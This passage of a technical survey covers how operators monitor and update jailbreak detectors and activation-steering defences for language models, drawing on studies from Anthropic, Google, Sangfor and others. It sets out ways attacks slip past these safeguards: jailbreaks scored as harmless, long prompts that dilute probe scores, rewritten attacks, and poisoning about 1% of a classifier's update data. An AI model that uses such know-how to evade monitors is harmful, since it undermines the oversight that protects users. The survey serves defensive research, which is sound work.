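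Long conversations may be another source of false alarms. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models from ten organisations drifted from their usual manner during long coding sessions, some almost immediately and others after tens of steps. Lu and colleagues simulated coding conversations of at most 15 turns. *ContextEcho* measured behaviour rather than capping strength, so it is unclear whether capping strength would also rise, but it would be sensible for operators to compare exchanges at similar points in a conversation.

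Some attacks may leave the capping strength low. Technical questions and practical how-to requests kept models in their usual role, so a request disguised as routine office work might cause little or no steering even if it asks for password-stealing software. In one test conversation, Qwen began by playing an insider trader and its projection fell, but ordinary requests for explanations later brought the projection back to the normal range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in only half of the repeated trials.

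In other designs, a new attack could reduce steering strength. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a system that steers less on prompts unlike its training examples. It does not steer at all on prompts less familiar than every prompt in a reference set. An operator of such a system should log how unfamiliar each prompt is and investigate both drops and increases in steering strength.

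A large rise in strength may also have little extra effect on the model. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) found that the effect of a larger scaling factor levelled off almost immediately, while steering more layers had a gradual effect. That experiment tested instruction-following, and jailbreak defences may behave differently.

### How steering changes later readings

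A probe that reads the state after steering measures the push as well as the user's text. For a linear probe in the steered layer, the total before conversion to a score between 0 and 1 becomes

new total = old total + strength × (probe weights · vector)

Steering at a constant strength shifts every total by the same amount, so the operator can adjust the threshold. If the strength varies, the operator can subtract the effect at each token, as long as the log contains the strength. In later layers the correction is only approximate, because the model has processed the altered state further.

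Capping can remove the signal completely. In the worked example, the second and third tokens have different projections before steering, but both are 4.0 afterwards. Lu and colleagues capped 8 neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, so the steering strengths in later layers partly reflect steering in earlier ones. It is therefore best to log the projection just before the first capped layer.

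Steering for harmless purposes can also mislead a probe. *Steering Externalities* found that vectors for compliance or for a fixed data format moved the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless prompts. A probe that reads the altered activations could give an attack a lower score. The data-format vector's strength also varied from token to token for reasons unrelated to safety, so the log should record each vector's strength separately.

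Steering also changes what the model writes, which affects all later readings. When Lu and colleagues replayed the insider-trading conversation with capping, the projection no longer fell at the start. An operator who watched only later projections would see less evidence of the attack because the defence had worked. Bosco and Srinivasan had the opposite problem, because text that the model wrote after a harmful prompt also scored high. A switch that checked every token would keep turning on and push replies towards refusal, so they checked each prompt once, before the reply.

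Training the model to notice steering is a poor substitute for a log, because the training can also make the model comply with more harmful requests. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that a model trained this way complied with 23% of 100 harmful requests even without steering, compared with 1% before the training.

### Adjusting the limit or trigger

Logged projections help an operator estimate the effect of a different limit. In the worked example, lowering the limit from 4 to 3 would steer only the third token, with a strength of 1.5. Raising it to 5 would steer all three tokens, with strengths of 0.4, 1.9 and 3.5. An operator who had only the strengths from the old limit could work out the effect of a lower limit but not a higher one, because a strength of 0 could come from a projection of 4.1 or 9. Both calculations are approximate, since a different limit could have changed the reply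 and therefore the later projections.

These calculations show how much steering a limit would cause, but the operator needs labelled examples to find out whether the limit would help. Lu and colleagues collected projections from 912,000 sample replies and tried limits at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between reducing harmful replies and preserving ability. An operator could repeat this comparison with recorded attacks and harmless exchanges from the audit sample.

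Recalculating the percentile automatically from live traffic would have the same drawback as holding the flag rate constant, because a new jailbreak that lowered many projections would also lower the limit.

An operator can adjust the trigger level of a conditional push. Lee and colleagues chose theirs by searching for the best balance between catching harmful prompts and leaving harmless ones alone. With logged matches, the operator could find prompts that fell just short of the trigger level and have reviewers label some of them before changing it.

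Lowet and Kurzeja propose raising the multiplier for a user or conversation with persistent jailbreak attempts. They didn't test this, but they found a gradual trade-off between stopping attacks and answering harmless requests as the multiplier increased. If an operator also used the total steering strength as an alarm, the first alarm would raise the multiplier, which would raise the strength and appear to confirm the alarm. The operator would also need a rule for lowering the multiplier again.

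Too much steering makes a model less useful. At the standard setting, Lowet and Kurzeja's methods and the constant push towards refusal made the model refuse harmless prompts 10 to 18 percentage points more often. Their methods also reduced performance in coding and tool use, but had little effect on knowledge and mathematics. When Zhao and colleagues removed the push towards compliance, Llama answered only 74% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, down from 98% with both pushes, and Gemma's share of wins in the answer-quality comparison fell from 48% to 33%. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), an ordinary steering method at high strengths reduced average performance on other tasks to near zero for two of the four steering goals.

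Steering can also change behaviour the operator didn't intend to affect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) aims to predict such changes from the unsteered model's output before anyone applies the vector. An operator who raises a limit should therefore test other behaviour as well as refusals.

The harm from steering a benign conversation also depends on the vector. A push towards refusal could leave a distressed user without help. When Lu and colleagues replayed simulated conversations with capping, the model stayed engaged with distressed users and suggested that they also seek support from other people. Without capping, it had encouraged their isolation. A high steering strength in such a conversation would be a false alarm for a jailbreak, but the steering could still be useful. The effect on harmless role-play is less clear, because none of the four ability tests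 measured fiction writing.

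## Experiments in updating a detector as attacks change

Moving a threshold or a steering limit helps only if the detector already scores attacks differently from harmless exchanges. When a new jailbreak scores the same as ordinary traffic, the operator has to change the classifier itself. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, which differ mainly in how much human labelling they need.

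### Retraining on the detector's own labels

For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on correctly labeled prompts from the first month and ran it unchanged on the following nine months. The detector reads only the prompt, before the main model replies. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

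The researchers then retrained the detector every week on its own labels. Each week's detector labelled the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. The researchers added these prompts to the training set as if every label were correct, and used the retrained detector the following week. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt gave the same result.

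A detector can learn from its own labels if attacks change slowly. Suppose it labels anything that scores above 0.5 as a jailbreak, and a slightly altered version of a known jailbreak scores 0.7. The detector labels it correctly, and retraining on that label raises the score to 0.95. A further altered version that would have scored 0.4 with the old detector now scores 0.7, so the new detector labels it correctly too. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) calls this gradual self-training, in which the model trained on each batch of data labels the next.

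If attackers had gone straight to the second alteration, it would have scored 0.4. The detector would have labelled it harmless, and retraining on that label would have pushed its score lower. *ADAPT* (2025), which studies the same problem in malware detection, calls this self-poisoning. *MORPH* (2024), also on malware, therefore combines a detector's own labels with some human ones.

### How far the results apply to a live service

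The jailbreaks came from real people, but Piet and colleagues simulated most of the dates and frequencies. To make 3,000 of the jailbreaks, they drew ten templates for each day from 76 on JailbreakChat, a website where users posted and voted on jailbreaks, and added a different harmful request to each. Half the draws favoured templates with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. The other 900 jailbreaks came from online forums, and the researchers checked them by hand.

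Each jailbreak template appears about 40 times on average. Once the detector has learned a template, later tests often repeat the same wording with a different request, which is much easier to recognise than a new method. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a detector retrained weekly can keep detecting a popular jailbreak as it spreads than that it can detect a new one on its first day.

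Jailbreaks also make up about a sixth of the data, far more than in live traffic. An average week has about 450 harmless prompts and 90 jailbreaks, so a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mislabel less than one harmless prompt a week. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million exchanges and 100 attacks a day, the same detector would mislabel about 10,000 harmless exchanges. These would make up 99% of the examples labeled as jailbreaks in its new training data, so an operator would need another check on flagged exchanges before training on them.

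Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector. Real attackers might change methods faster than the detector can be updated, or try to corrupt its training data. The study included only reusable jailbreaks that work in a single message.

### When self-labelling makes a detector worse

Piet and colleagues tested less favourable conditions too. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

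| Conditions | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Retraining only on the most uncertain tenth of prompts | 98.0% | 96.8% | Not tested |
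| A smaller model | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Retraining only a final layer of the usual model | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In four of the six rows, the detector did worse after retraining on its own labels than it did without retraining. Models trained on correct labels caught at least 99.7% of jailbreaks wherever the researchers tested them, so the poor results came from wrong labels rather than an inability to learn. A detector that had seen only one week of labelled data made more mistakes, which then entered its training set. Retraining only on prompts the detector is uncertain about saves computing time, but it is also most likely to mislabel those prompts.

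Apart from the first row, these figures come from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance. The comparison also depends on the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.3%, the detector with one week of initial labels caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 95.5% without it. It couldn't reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### Testing what a prompt does

A detector's own labels can't reveal a jailbreak that it scores as harmless. Piet and colleagues therefore designed a second method, called active monitoring, which checks a prompt's effect instead of its wording. It relies on the idea that a reusable jailbreak should also work with other harmful requests.

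1. A moderation tool checks the main model's reply, and the process continues only if the reply is harmful.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the wrapper, the reusable text around it. It did this correctly 95% of the time.
3. The system puts ten known harmful requests into the wrapper, one at a time, and sends each to a small language model. The requests cover ten kinds of harm, and the small model normally refuses all of them.
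4. The moderation tool identifies the kind of harm in each reply. If the replies contain at least five kinds, the system reports a jailbreak.

The last step counts kinds of harm because the number of harmful replies can be misleading. A long prompt that sets up a violent story may lead the model to continue that story no matter which request the system inserts. All ten replies would then be harmful but contain only one kind of harm.

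At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies. It missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, including those that failed. Some of the missed attempts combined a working wrapper with a request too mild to produce a harmful reply. The system would have another chance to catch such a wrapper when someone used it with a more harmful request.

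Active monitoring did worse than the self-labelling detector on the main dataset but much better on unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested both on prompts from AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attack programs that were absent from the dataset. Among prompts that produced harmful replies, active monitoring caught 51% of AutoDAN's and 79% of GCG's, while the self-labelling detector caught 10% and 14%. On the main dataset, active monitoring also caught three quarters of the successful jailbreaks that the self-labelling detector missed.

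The method would require a lot of computation in a large service. When the researchers ran about 19,700 ordinary user prompts through the small model, about 1,200 of the replies were marked as harmful. At that rate, the example service would have to test 600,000 exchanges a day, with ten requests each. A model with better safeguards would produce fewer harmful replies, so fewer exchanges would need testing. But a false-positive rate of 1% would still mean 100,000 false alarms a day. Piet and colleagues suggest using the method to alert analysts instead of to retrain a classifier automatically.

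Active monitoring can't detect a jailbreak that works for only one request. It can also miss a wrapper that works on the main model but not on the small model. An operator who keeps no text would have to run it before deleting the exchange, because it needs the full prompt.

### Rapid response from one example

Once an operator has found one working example of a new jailbreak, a language model can write many more like it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this approach with six jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, they asked a language model to write up to 1,000 versions of a single successful attack, with different harmful requests. They fine-tuned a classifier, Llama Guard 2, on these versions and on harmless prompts, then set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

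The update reduced the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies by 99.6%, averaged over three protected models. It also reduced the success rate of altered strategies, such as one that used a different encoding, by 93.6%. About 1.3% of attacks still succeeded when the researchers trained the classifier on the full set of generated versions, compared with 12% when they trained it on repeated copies of the original examples.

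Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns for a filter to block. The filter worked well against the original strategies but much less well against the altered ones. Fine-tuning worked better against both and raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts only slightly. The increase might be larger on other harmless prompts, because those used for training and testing came from the same collection.

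Rapid response depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can identify harmful replies after sending them. They warn that the approach may be inadequate if a single reply could cause serious harm. It is more useful when misuse requires many replies over a long period, or when people usually try a new jailbreak on minor requests first.

Attackers can also target the update. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic's safeguards use rapid response. They found that tampering with about 1% of an update's training data can make the classifier miss many harmful prompts or flag many harmless ones.

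### Later systems

Several later systems update their classifiers regularly. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that a fixed version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of plainly harmful prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when three unfamiliar jailbreak methods disguised them. *AdaptiveGuard* updates its classifier when prompts look unlike its training data. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published jailbreaks, for example every week or month. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a classifier on attacks from a program that continually generates new ones. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of harmful examples across nine benchmarks.

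*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the technology company Sangfor has used in its commercial safety classifier since April 2026. Staff collect new jailbreak methods from customers, red-teaming, research papers and security forums. An automated check also looks for new kinds of harm in live traffic. It measures how far each conversation's embedding is from the ten most similar training examples, keeps the most unusual conversations and groups them by similarity. A person reviews each group of at least 30 conversations and decides whether it is a new threat, a harmless change or noise.

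After a person confirms a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new jailbreak method, the harmless half includes ordinary requests written in the same style, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block the style itself. The system then keeps every example that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and some of the easier ones.

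This balance matters because a classifier can miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones. Before its update for role-play jailbreaks, Sangfor's classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 67% of harmless ones. The update reduced the share of harmless prompts flagged to 2% and left the share of harmful prompts caught almost unchanged. For requests about gambling, the old classifier caught only 43% of harmful prompts, and the update raised this to 99%.

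Ming and colleagues' classifier did clearly worse on both threats when they trained it only on hard examples than when they added some easy ones. *DriftGuard* (2026) also got better results from a mixture that included hard examples than from a balanced random sample.

An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in less common languages, for which the language models generated poor training examples.

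Ming and colleagues also tested *AdaptiveGuard* on their threats. It never responded to two new kinds of misinformation because the prompts looked like ordinary text. *DriftGuard* found a related problem in dated online comments, where signs of identity-based abuse changed without triggering a general drift alarm.

Sangfor could start updates automatically but has chosen to keep human confirmation, which slows the process slightly but makes it harder for an attacker to put false examples into the training data.

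### Audit and repair after an alarm

Sandoval and Topcu tested Regime-Conditional Verification (RCV), a system that goes from an alarm to a repair with much less human work. It uses the probes described earlier, which estimate how likely each of a classifier's verdicts is to be wrong. RCV also uses these estimates to raise an alarm. It counts doubtful "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately and uses CUSUM to detect a sustained rise in either count.

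After an alarm, the operator labels 300 exchanges, refits the probes, and tests them on a separate set of 300 labeled exchanges. The new probes pass if their true-positive rate is at most five percentage points lower than before the change and their false-positive rate is at most five points higher. If they fail, the operator adds another 300 labels and tries again, up to four attempts in total. If all four fail, the operator fine-tunes the classifier itself.

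The researchers simulated ten campaigns, each with ten random variations. Each campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 exchanges. RCV raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. The alarm therefore typically came about 7,300 exchanges after the campaign began, and about 420 of those exchanges were part of the campaign.

These "attacks" were kinds of harm, such as fraud or disinformation, that the researchers had left out of the probes' training, not new jailbreak methods. A probe that recognises fraud without having trained on it might still miss a harm it did train on when a new jailbreak method disguises the request.

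RCV detected campaigns only slightly faster than a KS test on the classifier's scores. The KS test detected every campaign, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in 90 clean streams, while RCV raised 14. At RCV's rate, the example service would get about 80 false alarms a day. RCV's main advantage is that the operator can repair its probes quickly without changing the classifier.

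The repair passed the acceptance test in 79 of the 100 runs, usually on the first attempt. When Sandoval and Topcu let the audits use all the available data, the number rose to 87. But the new probes caught more harm than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 runs that passed. They caught the same amount in 27 and less in 8. The median gain was 1.4 points, so some of the old probes may already have been good enough to pass.

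Fine-tuning had a larger effect in the one case the researchers tried. It raised the classifier's true-positive rate by 6.3 points, but in four of five runs the classifier then blocked too many harmless exchanges. All five versions met the standard on a large test set when refitted probes corrected their verdicts.

The audits would be much less informative in a real service. In the simulation, each audit had the same share of campaign exchanges as the traffic when the alarm went off, typically about 35 of the 300 labeled exchanges. If a campaign sent 1,000 attacks a day to the example service, a random sample of 300 exchanges would contain 0.03 of them on average. The operator would have to concentrate the audit on doubtful verdicts and weight the results, as in the sampling plan described earlier.

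Repeated repairs also led to missed attacks. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of campaigns and added each campaign to the reference traffic after repairing the probes. In two of them, the last campaign raised no alarm. By then, earlier campaigns made up 54% of the reference traffic in one sequence and 43% in the other, so another attack no longer looked unusual.

### Adjusting a classifier without new labels

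Sometimes a classifier still separates harmful exchanges from harmless ones, but its threshold is in the wrong place. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied this problem in probes after the main model had changed. They had set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the probe ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before.

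To correct the false-positive rate, the researchers ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and moved the threshold to the score that 1% of them reached. This brought the rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target on average. It required no new labels because the operator already knew the stored prompts were harmless.

The stored set has to be free of harmful prompts, because even a few can push the threshold far too high. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold depends on the ten or so highest scores. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the set with harmful prompts that the probe scored highly, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

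Leong tried a more ambitious adjustment for changes in what users write, based on conformal prediction. Here, a classifier can answer "harmless", "harmful", both or neither, and the system treats the last two as uncertain. The method uses labelled examples to set how cautious the classifier is, so that its answer includes the correct label about 90% of the time. This percentage is called coverage.

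Coverage can fall when traffic changes. To restore it after an alarm, Leong's system gave more weight to old labelled examples that resembled the new traffic. It set the weights using a simple model trained to tell old embeddings from new ones. Weights could range from 0.1 for examples that looked clearly old to 10 for those that looked new.

For three of the four classifiers, the simple model separated old examples from new ones perfectly. Every old example got a weight of 0.1, so the weights did not change their relative importance. On paraphrased harmful prompts, Llama Guard's coverage was 17.5% without the weights and 19.0% with them. The exception was DeBERTa, whose coverage rose from 39.5% to 78.5%.

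The software gave no warning of the failure. One common diagnostic, the effective sample size, was at its maximum of 300. A high value normally means that many examples contribute to the result, but here it meant that all the weights were equal. An operator who uses this method should check the weights directly.

Embeddings with hundreds or thousands of dimensions make this failure more likely, because a few hundred examples can differ by chance in enough ways for a model to separate them. Leong confirmed this for Text-Moderation by splitting unchanged traffic into two random groups. The simple model identified the groups with 94% accuracy on the examples it had trained on, but did little better than chance on other examples.

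When the new traffic consisted of public jailbreaks, reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The method failed again for ShieldGemma at 64 dimensions and for both classifiers at 128. Leong didn't measure whether the reduction restored coverage for other kinds of traffic.

Even the successful results are hard to interpret. The old labelled examples were all harmless and the new ones were all labelled harmful, so the test changed both the wording and the kind of prompt. Leong also didn't measure how often the classifiers gave both answers, which matters because a classifier that always answered "harmless or harmful" would have 100% coverage but be useless.

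### Acceptance tests before an update

Since any of these updates can make a classifier worse, an operator needs a rule for when to deploy one. Sangfor's rule uses the F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate into a number from 0 to 100. A new version must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data. Versions that narrowly fail get a second round of training. After two failures, a person takes over. Each version starts from the same base model instead of the previous version, so the company can discard a bad update completely.

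The test should cover both missed attacks and false positives. *WAPP* (2026) gives an example from web firewalls, which block malicious requests to websites. Rules learned from clean traffic blocked all ten test attacks on a login field. When 1% of the training records were malicious, the rules became unsafe, but they would still have passed a test that measured only false positives, because that rate stayed at zero. A defence against the tampering fixed that problem but pushed the false-positive rate above the 5% limit.

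The operator should also test each kind of harm separately. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who could tamper with an update to the main model. For one of three targeted kinds of harm, the tampering reduced detection in three of five runs without triggering either of two general checks. A test on labelled harmful prompts covering all three kinds of harm found every case.

Small tests can easily give the wrong result. In one of Sandoval and Topcu's acceptance tests, only 47 of the 300 examples were harmful, so each one changed the true-positive rate by about two points. The refitted probes failed that test but passed one with 2,820 examples. To measure a true-positive rate of about 80% with a standard error of one point, an operator would need about 1,600 harmful examples. Most of these could come from recorded attacks, because the test doesn't need the same share of attacks as live traffic.

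A large service needs a much stricter limit on false positives than Sandoval and Topcu's test, which allows a rise of five percentage points. In the example service, that rise would add 500,000 false alarms a day. Shadow deployment can measure much smaller changes without labels, because nearly all of the new version's extra flags will be false alarms.

A classifier can also get slowly worse even though each update passes its tests. Sangfor compares each version with the one before it, and Sandoval and Topcu reset their standard after each repair. A classifier that lost five points in each of six updates could pass every time and end up 30 points worse. Sangfor's didn't decline this way: its F1 score on the first new threat was 96.7 after the first update and 96.2 after the sixth. Also comparing each new version with a fixed early one would guard against gradual decline.

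## Measurements from live traffic at AI companies

Researchers who simulate traffic have to assume what ordinary users write and how often attackers appear. A company with a live service can instead measure its classifiers on real conversations. It can reliably count how many exchanges a classifier flags, but it learns much less about how many attacks the classifier misses, because nobody knows how many attacks the traffic contained.

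### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

The most detailed published figures come from Cunningham and colleagues, whose final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes. When the probe's score passes a first threshold, a second classifier, made by fine-tuning the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange too. The system then combines the two:

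final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × second classifier's score

Both scores are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a probability of 0.80 and the second classifier gives it 0.10. The log-odds are 1.39 and −2.20, so the final score is −0.23, or a probability of 0.44. If the second classifier had given 0.60 instead, the final probability would be 0.72. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would block the exchange only with the higher second score.

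Combining the probe's scores with those of the Haiku classifier helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the scores of two separate text classifiers did with each other. Together, the probe and the Haiku classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same exchanges they used for testing, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

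Only escalated exchanges have a score from the second classifier, so running a KS test on final scores to detect drift would mix two kinds of score. The probe's score is better for tracking drift because every exchange has one.

### From a public dataset to live traffic

A false alarm at the first stage doesn't stop the user from getting an answer, so Anthropic set the two thresholds by different rules. In an earlier two-stage version, which used a small language model instead of a probe as the first stage, it set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of recorded red-team attacks. About 10% of traffic then went to the second stage. It set the second threshold so that the second classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between people and ChatGPT.

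A public dataset lets developers choose a threshold before release and without reading their own customers' conversations, but it is only a rough guide to live traffic. Anthropic used the 0.1% rule for three systems, which then flagged 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of live exchanges. At those rates, the example service with 10 million exchanges a day would have between 3,600 and 7,300 flags a day, rather than the 10,000 predicted from WildChat. Overestimating the flag rate spares users some refusals, but the operator could have lowered the threshold and caught more attacks without exceeding the planned number of flags.

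Shadow deployment lets a company measure escalation and flag rates instead of guessing them. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the final system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 of those escalated. At these rates, the example service would have 550,000 escalations and 5,000 flags a day.

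The escalation rate is useful mainly for detecting large changes, or changes within small segments of traffic. A new jailbreak could raise the probe's score, and so the escalation rate, even if the second stage doesn't flag it. But escalations are more numerous than flags, so their daily count varies more. If escalations followed a Poisson distribution, their daily standard deviation would be about 740, and a campaign would need about 2,200 extra escalations in a day to stand out by three standard deviations, compared with about 212 extra flags.

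Shadow deployment also can't measure how people respond to a refusal. A harmless user may rephrase the request and trigger a second flag, and an attacker may try fifty variations. It's unclear how much the 0.05% reflects such effects, because the paper's main text attributes the figure to the shadow deployment, while an appendix says the flag rates of all four systems come from the first week after each one went live.

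### What the comparison with older systems rests on

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk attack is one that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Share of live traffic flagged | High-risk attacks found in red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
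| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The saving in computation is the best-supported result. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single classifier and about 8 times less than the earlier two-stage system. The second figure can be checked. In the earlier system, the first stage accounted for about 77% of the computation because a language model had to read everything. Replacing that model with a probe removes nearly all of the first stage's computation and leaves about 6.4 units for the second stage. Cutting the escalated share from 10% to 5.5% reduces this to 3.5 units, which matches the table. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the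 classifiers it published in 2025.

The improvement in flag rate depends on the baseline. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop, from the 0.38% that the company reported in 2025 to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design and set its thresholds on WildChat, it flagged only 0.073% of live traffic. The drop from that figure is 32%. The final system flagged 39% more than the two-stage system that came just before it. All three comparisons use real traffic, and they differ because the company ran different versions with different thresholds on traffic from different weeks.

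The summary also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that are refused. If attacks are rare, the two rates are nearly equal, so the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, though the measurement puts no limit on the rate of missed attacks.

To fill this gap, Anthropic had red-teamers test the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. That is a low rate per attempt, but so few findings make it hard to rank the systems. If the final system were as easy to break as the earlier two-stage one, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. The same calculation for the oldest design in the table gives a 12% chance of one or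 none. So there is fairly good evidence that the final system is stronger than the oldest one, but only weak evidence that it is stronger than its immediate predecessor. The comparison is also harder because Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the test questions between campaigns.

### Google's probes and very long prompts

Google has put probes into public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues, whose research informed that deployment, do not report flag rates for the live probes. They tested candidate probes on data that differed from the training data in ways they expected live traffic to differ. The harmless examples were sampled from real user traffic, with personal information removed. Those used for training came from one Google product, and those used for testing were coding requests from another.

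Long prompts caused the worst failures. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They built test prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens by surrounding a short request with code.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (weighted average) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
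| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A plain average fails because the harmful part of the prompt is so small. If 100 tokens score 10 and the other 900,000 score 0, the average is about 0.001. An attention probe learns to give relevant tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens can still outweigh them. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but a longer prompt has more chances to contain a harmless token that happens to score high. Kramár and colleagues chose the fourth design, which takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest.

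In shadow deployment on long traffic, the probe in the second row of the table would raise almost no false alarms. An operator who looked only at its flag rate would think it was working well, even though it missed seven out of eight attacks. Recording prompt length wouldn't reveal the failure by itself, but it would show the operator how much traffic was longer than anything in the training data. The operator could then insert known attacks into long prompts and test the probe on them, as the researchers did.

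Language models used as classifiers can also miss long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of them, but the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4%. A cascade that sends uncertain cases to a small model could therefore let through attacks that its probe had caught.

Other changes in traffic remained difficult for the chosen probe. It missed 8.6% of short, direct attacks, 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns, and 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to look less suspicious. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7% of these rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

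The chosen probe also flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts, which would mean 70,000 flags a day if all of the example service's traffic were of this kind. It did so even though the researchers gave the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as much weight as the missed-attack rate when they set the threshold. This weighting protects ordinary users less than it seems to, because it applies to error rates rather than the number of errors. Harmless exchanges outnumber attacks 100,000 to one in the example service, so the weighting treats one missed attack as 10,000 times as bad as one false alarm. That may be reasonable for serious cyberattacks, but an operator should choose it deliberately.

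### Asking the model to assess the conversation

A slower check can use a much more capable classifier, such as the model that has just replied, which is already running. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each reply, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what type of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

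The results of processing the conversation are still in memory, so the only extra work is reading the instruction and writing a few tokens. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the added computation at under 2%, based on live traffic. A separate classifier of similar ability would have to process the whole conversation again.

Anthropic trained Claude for the task in two steps. First, Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, applied the full safety rules to example conversations, and Claude learned to produce the same assessments. This step trained Claude only on the assessments, so that it wouldn't also learn to imitate the harmful requests. Second, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for a valid format, correct labels and a review priority close to the stronger model's.

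At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. More capable models did better. 凤凰网 reports that across four model sizes tested at the same false-positive rate, detection rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. Because 96% is higher than Fable 5's 78%, the two figures presumably come from different test sets.

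Anthropic also removed all examples of one kind of harm, such as cyberattacks or financial fraud, from the training data. Claude detected the missing kind almost as well as before, and detection rates for fraud stayed above 80%. This is encouraging for operators who can't predict the next type of misuse. However, like the campaigns that Sandoval and Topcu simulated, the experiment tested unfamiliar harms, not unfamiliar ways of disguising them.

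### From flags to accounts

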